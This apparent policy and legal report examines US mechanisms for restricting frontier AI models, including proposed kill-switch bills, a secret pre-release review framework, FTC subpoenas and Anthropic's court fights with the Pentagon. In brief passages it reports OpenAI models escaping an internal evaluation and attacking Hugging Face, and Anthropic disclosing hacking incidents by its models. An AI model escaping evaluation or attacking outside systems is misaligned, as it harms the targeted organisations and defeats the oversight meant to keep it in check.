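| Review by officials | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days | Hearing on request, decision within 30 days |
| Review by courts | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | Federal trial court in Washington, usually only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

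The Kill Switch Act would also require large developers to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no existing law guarantees this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, stresses that officials could order a slowdown as well as a shutdown. The bill requires the response to be proportionate to the incident.

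A petition to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. But the fine, at $20 million a day, would be less than a sixth of Anthropic's daily sales at the May run rate. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's models were undergoing an internal evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped. The bill would not have covered the June suspension of Fable 5, because finding a jailbreak does not by itself meet any of the triggers.

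The Kill Switch Act also conflicts with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, which rested partly on the fear that the company could disable Claude. The Act would require developers to be able to disable their models, with no exemption for copies the military runs. The agency writing the detailed rules would have to decide whether Anthropic should build the remote switch it told the courts it did not have.

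The FRONTIER Act puts tighter limits on officials. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), if a developer asked for a hearing on a provisional order, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order there. The Secretary would also have to lift any order once the risk had passed. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The bill would also require published safety plans, independent audits and incident reports. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached".

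The bill's most important clause for the balance of power would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed it. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so officials could still use export controls instead whenever they preferred.

This protection has gaps. Officials could cite foreign espionage rather than catastrophic risk as their reason for acting, which is close to what Lutnick did in June. A developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason. The clause also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from a developer it dislikes.

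The FRONTIER Act would also prevent courts from hearing most challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A developer could raise constitutional objections to the law itself, but might otherwise wait 45 days for a judge to hear its challenge. The June order lasted 18 days, so an order as weak as that one could end before any court considered it.

Both bills face objections about who would be harmed by a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to companies whose work depends on a model that might suddenly become unavailable. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by having rule-makers consider moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. That would help with many office tasks, but less with work that only the newest model can do.

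The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse. It accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but argues that the Trump administration's record of retaliation makes an unchecked power dangerous. Whichever law officials use, it wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override an order. It regards both bills as early attempts.

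Neither bill had made much progress by September. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to speed up a bill requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms, but the Senate blocked him, according to Mark's *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026).

### Amodei's plan to slow development

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed letting officials prevent or discourage the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, though it warned against overly broad powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this with aircraft safety testing, because the government could block or reverse a release that failed. Under a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier, an evaluator could not block a release.

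Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for the government to have the power to block risky training, so officials could intervene before a model was finished. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, dates the plan to November 30. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the plan's other principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside developers, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

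The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Unlike an emergency order, it would apply to every developer in advance, and officials would not have to prove that a particular model is dangerous. It would also give officials less opportunity to single out a company they dislike.

Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The much shorter voluntary wait fits the company's position that it will not slow down much on its own while its rivals continue.

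In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to an earlier version of the plan in September. He agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but he doubted that the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His objection is strongest against voluntary measures, because a developer can abandon them when they become expensive. A wait required by law might hurt the leader most, because rivals a few months behind could use the time to catch up.

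## Government requests before release and investigations

Officials can delay a new AI model without a legal order. OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in June 2026, but limited the launch to a small group of customers at the government's request, although no statute required it to agree.

### Why a request can work as well as an order

A developer that receives such a request has to guess what will happen if it refuses. Officials may do nothing, or they may hurt the company with an unrelated power such as an export control or a purchasing ban. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed developers that officials could do the latter.

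Waiting is also usually cheaper than a suspension. A developer that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones, and few customers depend on the new model yet. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $50 million, and a suspension after launch would cost $20 million a day for 18 days, or $360 million. Under the yielding condition, the developer should wait if it thinks the chance of a suspension is above about 14% ($50 million ÷ $360 million).

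Nobody outside the government knows how likely officials are to carry out the threat again. A developer could find out by refusing a request, but that would put its best product at risk, so officials may never have to act on the threat a second time. They hardly need to state it either, although Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close in his July testimony to Congress.

A developer that delays a release may still lose customers to rivals. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) warned that limits on American releases could slow US innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

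### The executive order of June 2

The government had been testing some models since 2024 under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In early May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements, and the two older ones were updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that he changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days for government review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The final order allowed up to 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives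 had argued that a longer period would slow releases.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
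3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though many summaries describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model, so a cooperative developer could wait well over a month before selling it to the public.

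The classified threshold also makes it harder for developers to stay out of the process. A developer can't check for itself whether its model falls below the threshold, so it has to ask officials, who then know about the model.

The order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This promise is limited because another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the order's wording when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept a model for 40 days.

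### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the suspension of the Anthropic models. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

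OpenAI complied with the government access process because it thought cooperation was the best way to reach wider availability, but it did not believe this kind of process should become the "long-term default".

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became widely available the next day, after a 13-day wait.

The agencies were still designing the voluntary process at the time. OpenAI had a request and a list of customers, but no published standard for when the restriction would end.

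Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as a sign that the government was applying a policy to the whole industry, not just Anthropic. On July 21, Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. This offers some support for Lee's view, but early access alone does not show that Google waited for permission.

### The framework nobody has published

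The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported, but smaller developers were unhappy that the rules were private.

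Outsiders also objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

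The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without any legal authority.

Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the 132 pages the government sent in mid-September revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the lists of trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

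On October 30, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records:

| Records | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 |
| A draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 |
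| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners they could give early access to | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The government said that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also cited commercial confidentiality, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

Secrecy is easy to defend for the lists of trusted partners, which came from developers' confidential customer records and would show hackers which companies held a powerful new model. Those reasons would not justify withholding every rule about deadlines or appeals. In August a White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified. But the October refusal relied partly on the exemption for classified information. The government may have classified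 the framework in the meantime, or the official may have been speaking loosely.

Even without the records, the index shows that the first message to a developer was sent the day before OpenAI's limited preview, over a month before the framework was complete. The messages continued for more than six weeks after the framework was complete. Officials were therefore clearing individual customers throughout the summer, but the index does not show whether they ever rejected one.

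Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6. The framework was still unpublished, and the public did not know which models it covered or which companies had joined.

### The argument that this is licensing

A licensing system lets officials decide who may sell a product, by what standard and when. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration now makes all three decisions for the most powerful AI models. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but thinks the classified standard, the vetted partners, the June suspension and the clearance of GPT-5.6 together amount to one.

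The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but people on the right reached a similar conclusion. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House on AI in 2025, argued that its voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary preapproval system. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he wrote that events had proved him right. Lawfare took the same view in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

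Business lawyers were more restrained. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted that it set up extensive government procedures, including classified testing by the NSA. The Mondaq commentary advised that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declined would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

The label matters partly because an openly declared licensing system would need a legal basis. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. If requests achieve the same result as required permits, the administration has avoided both Congress and the courts.

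Control over releases could also give officials leverage on unrelated matters. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned before the order that when government approval is the only barrier to a developer's revenue, an administration can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and end with restrictions on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules the public might not find out.

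### The argument for early access

The order's supporters can point to a real danger, because attackers and defenders can use the same models to find software flaws. If hospitals, banks and utilities get a new model a few weeks early, they can repair their systems before attackers get it. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen cyber defence.

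This argument grew stronger after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed three hacking incidents involving its own models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a review before release could give earlier warning of vulnerabilities and ways a model could be abused.

The burden has also been modest so far. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, and OpenAI could serve selected customers in the meantime. A delay that short is reasonable for a model that might help people attack a power grid, provided that officials used the time to test it or protect likely targets.

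Companies' consent is harder to interpret. Developers made testing agreements in 2024 and May 2026, before the June suspension, which is good evidence that they accepted some government testing willingly. But the 2024 agreements only gave the government access to models for testing and did not make release depend on the result. The companies that accepted the framework in August had already seen Anthropic lose two products, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what they wanted. The same is true of the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with Trump in late September, though *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

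The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. But officials who believe a model could cripple a hospital have strong reason not to accept a refusal, so as the danger grows, it becomes less plausible that developers are free to refuse.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the system behind the June suspension arbitrary and "the worst version" of licensing.

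### What evidence would settle the question

The disagreement is partly about whether a developer can refuse and partly about whether officials ask only for what cyber risk justifies. These are separate questions, since a government could run a compulsory system fairly.

| Evidence | Suggests a compulsory or abusive system | Suggests a voluntary, proportionate one |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a covered model without waiting | Officials punish it | Officials object but take no further action |
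| The text of the framework | Release depends on official approval | The developer may release after a fixed period, whatever the testers conclude |
| The messages about trusted partners | Officials reject customers without security reasons | Officials object rarely and give security reasons |
| Waiting times for models with similar hacking abilities | Officials' critics wait longer | Waits are about the same |
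| Changes that officials request | They concern speech, politics or military contracts | They concern hacking safeguards |

A refusal would be the most informative of these, but also the least likely, for the same reasons that the requests are effective. If every developer complies, outsiders can't tell by watching releases whether they did so willingly or out of fear. The framework's text would help, although officials could still punish a developer that followed it exactly.

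The evidence so far favours the critics on whether developers can refuse. OpenAI wanted an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after officials agreed. Kessler's testimony linked the voluntary process to the power BIS had used against Anthropic. A developer preparing a powerful model in July would have taken a serious risk by treating approval as optional.

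There is much less evidence that officials abused this control after June. OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, but it still had to wait. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and nobody has shown that they demanded anything unrelated to security in return. It is therefore fair to call this process "de facto licensing", but the delay may have been justified.

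### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, applies pressure much more slowly. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

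The FTC's authority comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For example, a developer might break this rule by advertising a safeguard it knows to be unreliable. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, which might include releasing a model that exposes people's private data.

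This legal basis is much stronger than the one behind the June requests, because Congress wrote the law and it applies to businesses across the economy. But it also gives developers another reason to publish less, since a deception case depends on what a company told the public.

Subpoenas do not take a model off the market. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce its demand. The immediate burdens are lawyers' fees, executives' time, and the risk that embarrassing documents become public. The fees are minor for companies with billions of dollars in quarterly sales.

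The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, but companies often settle by accepting an order that governs their conduct for 20 years. Violating such an order can lead to large penalties. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over its privacy practices and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A settlement might require regular outside audits or particular safeguards. Such terms would probably cost less per day than the June suspension did, but they could bind Anthropic long after a new administration had dropped the informal requests.

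## How far and how fast courts can undo an order

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in two courts, and by the end of September it had won in one and lost in the other. It negotiated an end to the June export order before any known court ruling. How much a court can help a developer depends heavily on which law officials used, and even a complete victory may come too late to save much money.

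### Why one dispute became two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes on March 3, and challenges to each go to a different court. A company can contest a Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging federal agency decisions. The losing side can then appeal to a regional appeals court, which for California is the Ninth Circuit. Challenges to Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's contractor boycott also belonged in a trial court.

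Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to a Section 4713 designation, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written by a lawyer at a technology trade group that backed Anthropic. The California trial judge therefore could not cancel that designation, even if she found Anthropic's arguments persuasive.

### A first ruling in 17 days

A judge considering a preliminary injunction mainly asks whether the company will probably win its case and whether, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. At this stage, the judge does not make a final decision about who is right.

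Judge Rita Lin held a first conference the day after Anthropic sued, heard arguments two weeks later, and granted an injunction on March 26. She thought Anthropic would probably prove that the government had punished it for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (Tillman, 2026) quotes her as saying the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company.

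The injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the two posts. Judge Lin delayed it for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend it. The government appealed on April 2 but never requested an emergency suspension. It may have seen little need for one because the Section 4713 designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

### The California judgment

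On August 27, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The ruling covered every claim except one and certain claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or no relevant action.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were protected, that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech. As evidence of motive, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance" and a statement in Michael's memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

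The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Its lawyers undermined this argument by saying that the Pentagon feared secret changes to future models regardless of the contract's terms. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the terms. Her conclusion goes a little far, because a supplier that accepted might have kept the Pentagon's trust. The timing is better evidence of retaliation, since the government's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public.

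Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment, which generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right. Damage to a company's reputation can support a claim only if the company also loses something it was entitled to, such as the right to compete for government work. Judge Lin relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

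A hearing could have made a practical difference, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models before Hegseth signed anything.

Judge Lin found that Hegseth had also broken Section 3252. The statute refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, which she read as meaning hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its objections openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, including seriously considering milder measures. The government called these errors harmless, but she replied that the skipped steps might have changed his decision.

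She also thought the official reasons were a pretext. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

The court cancelled the Section 3252 designation and the contractor boycott, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. It refused to delay the judgment by seven days, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

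Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Such uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which the judgment allows, but not for a government-wide ban.

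### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also made an *ultra vires* claim, arguing that Trump had no legal power to order every agency to stop using its technology. Judge Lin rejected it because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing. Under a Supreme Court precedent, an allegation that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim.

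Losing this claim did Anthropic little harm, since its other claims were enough to stop the agencies. But the loss means a president could still order a similar ban for reasons unrelated to speech, after giving the company notice. A developer fighting an export order would also have to rely much more heavily on the kind of claim that Anthropic lost.

### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 for a stay of the Section 4713 designation. Judges consider whether the company has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would hurt the government, and what the public interest requires.

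The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on April 8, denied Anthropic a stay without deciding who was likely to win the case. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses even if it won. But they gave more weight to avoiding judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict than to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

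Anthropic's attempts to calm its customers hurt its case in court. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them, and had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes. The judges cited both statements as reasons to doubt the size of the damage. A developer in this position needs to reassure its customers, but doing so can weaken its argument to judges that the harm is serious.

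Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the refusal a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The refusal's practical effect was narrower, since Anthropic could still work with other agencies.

The judges did agree to speed up the case. They also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, a question that became important to the final ruling.

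### What it means to "manipulate" a product

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. They disagreed about the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

Section 4713 concerns the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use or operation. Anthropic argued that this definition requires hostile intent.

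According to CCIA, the majority gave both disputed verbs neutral meanings. It read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, the secretary has to consider what Anthropic does, regardless of its motives.

Judge Henderson read the same words as describing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

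Some of the wording supports the majority. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although the 2010 statute had used the narrower word "adversary". Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which would be unnecessary if every item required malice.

The rest of the list supports Henderson's reading. Courts often read a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" as covering things similar to the specific examples before it, and this list begins with sabotage. The majority's definitions also cover ordinary business, since every software company arranges and controls its product. If a company sells the Pentagon a mapping program for 500 computers and doesn't allow its use on more, few people would call that a supply chain risk.

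The majority could reply that the secretary must also find an exclusion necessary to protect national security, which should rule out such cases. That requirement is a weak safeguard if judges defer to his finding.

The definition also fits Anthropic's training of its models better than its usage policy. The policy did not change how Claude Gov worked, but training does change a model, so the majority had a stronger argument when it pointed to Anthropic's influence over future versions.

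Henderson's reading fits the definition as a whole better, but the words "any person" rule out the idea that Congress meant only foreign enemies. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also agrees with her, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points while Congress's own words described different threats.

### How far judges defer on national security

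The two courts interpreted different statutes, so Anthropic could in theory have been a supply chain risk under one and not the other. Judge Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and fair procedure, while the D.C. Circuit found no violation of either.

The two cases came out differently partly because the D.C. case concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain, where judges are especially reluctant to interfere, while much of the California case concerned civilian agencies and private companies. But the scope of the measures does not fully explain the difference, because Judge Lin also cancelled the Section 3252 designation, which covered only national security systems.

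The deeper disagreement is about how much evidence the Pentagon needs before acting on distrust. The D.C. majority said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". Judge Lin was willing to defer too, but she wanted some concrete reason to suspect sabotage and found none. She was also troubled that the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

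Her approach protects better against abuse, because an official can claim to distrust any critic, but the D.C. approach lets the Pentagon protect its weapons without waiting for proof of sabotage. A court could address both concerns by letting the Pentagon drop a supplier easily but requiring evidence before the Pentagon labels that supplier a national security risk.

### Where the appeals stand

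On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedents. The decision is hard to reconcile with the Hesai ruling, in which the same court required advance notice unless the government showed a specific need for urgency.

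The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. A rehearing is therefore possible, but three selected cases are too few to estimate the odds reliably, and full-court rehearings are rare.

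In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October. The Ninth Circuit had paused it in April, at the government's request, to wait for the D.C. ruling. The appeal matters less now because a final judgment replaced the injunction in August. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, so its deadline would have been October 26. The Clearinghouse's case summary, last revised on October 19, mentions no appeal from that judgment, and it is unclear whether the government filed one later.

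### Why export orders are harder to challenge

The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from most of the APA, including its provisions for court review. A developer therefore can't ask a judge to cancel an export order because the evidence was thin or the reasoning was arbitrary. Those two arguments were among Anthropic's most successful against the Section 3252 designation.

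A developer can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials plainly exceeded their legal powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, known as an *ultra vires* claim, and Anthropic lost such a claim in California. In a 2025 case about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend an export restriction on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown a clear enough violation of the Act.

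The June order had serious legal weaknesses, particularly the Commerce Department's apparent failure to identify the models as emerging technologies and its long-standing view that remote access is not an export. Under ordinary APA review, these might have defeated it. But a judge who thought the order was probably unlawful might still have let it stand, because the military intelligence rule gave Lutnick a second legal basis and the law on remote access was unsettled.

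A retaliation claim would also have been harder to prove than in the Pentagon case. Trump and Hegseth had insulted Anthropic in the same posts that announced its punishment. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and no public account of it mentions the company's opinions. Officials are much harder to sue for retaliation when they keep their anger out of the official documents. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by a federal employees' union because the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points that accompanied an executive order, and the order itself had a legitimate security basis.

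A due process claim might have been Anthropic's best option, because the company had only about 90 minutes to comply and received no written evidence of the alleged bypass. The government would have replied that the danger was urgent, and the D.C. Circuit later accepted a similar argument from the Pentagon.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic that makes tools for litigation lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in a federal court in Washington on June 23. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company's software team includes Canadians working in Canada.

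Legion said it had instantly lost the newest tool its core development depended on. It called the damage immediate, irreparable and a threat to its existence, arguing that it could never recover an advantage lost while Fable 5 was unavailable. These claims come from 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic thanked the government at the time for working to resolve the matter quickly.

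Without Legion's financial accounts, it is hard to assess the claim that a suspension of less than two weeks threatened the company's survival. Other Claude models were still available, although Legion's Canadian engineers may have worked more slowly with them.

Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case is known. The government could have asked the court to dismiss the suit as moot because there was no longer an order to block. Legion could have answered that officials cannot end a case simply by pausing the disputed conduct, and pointed out that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back. If the suit had continued, Legion would still have faced the APA exemption.

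The suit therefore did not settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Officials can impose another short order that is open to the same legal doubts, and lift it before a judge resolves them.

### How long each route took

| Route | Period | Days | Result for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation over the export order | June 12 to June 30 | 18 | Both models return, in exchange for commitments |
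| California injunction | February 27 posts to March 26 | 27 | Temporary relief from everything except the Section 4713 designation |
| D.C. Circuit decision on a stay | March 3 determination to April 8 | 36 | No relief |
| California judgment | February 27 posts to August 27 | 181 | Section 3252 designation, government-wide ban and boycott set aside |
| D.C. Circuit ruling | March 3 determination to September 25 | 206 | Section 4713 designation upheld |

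Judge Lin delayed the injunction by seven days, so it took effect only on April 2, the 34th day. Anthropic had also spent ten days preparing its case before it sued.

Negotiation was faster than even an unusually quick court victory would have been. If Anthropic had sued on June 12, the evening the export order arrived, and a judge had ruled within seventeen days, as Judge Lin did, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. With the same seven-day delay, it would have taken effect on July 6, after customers had regained Fable 5.

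A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes before hearing the other side in full. But judges are cautious when officials say foreign spies may be about to obtain a dangerous technology, especially if the evidence is secret.

The D.C. Circuit took 206 days, which is quick for an appeals court and included extra rounds of written argument that continued until August 3. The delay still favoured the government because the designation was in force throughout.

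### What a late victory is worth

A court victory generally does not compensate the developer for lost sales. The APA lets judges cancel unlawful measures but not award money damages, and the government is immune from many other claims for compensation. In the yielding condition, a victory can only reduce T, the number of days the developer loses money.

An early injunction is therefore worth much more than the same ruling months later. A total halt that cost a developer $129 million a day in sales would cost it about $3.5 billion if an injunction ended the halt on day 27, and about $23.3 billion if the developer had to wait 181 days for a final judgment. Few start-ups could survive that long, so without early relief most would have to accept the government's terms even if they were certain to win eventually.

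A late judgment can still help a company when the measure against it has no end date. The Section 3252 designation was permanent, so a judgment after six months could protect years of future sales. Anthropic's finance chief expected the full restrictions to cost billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

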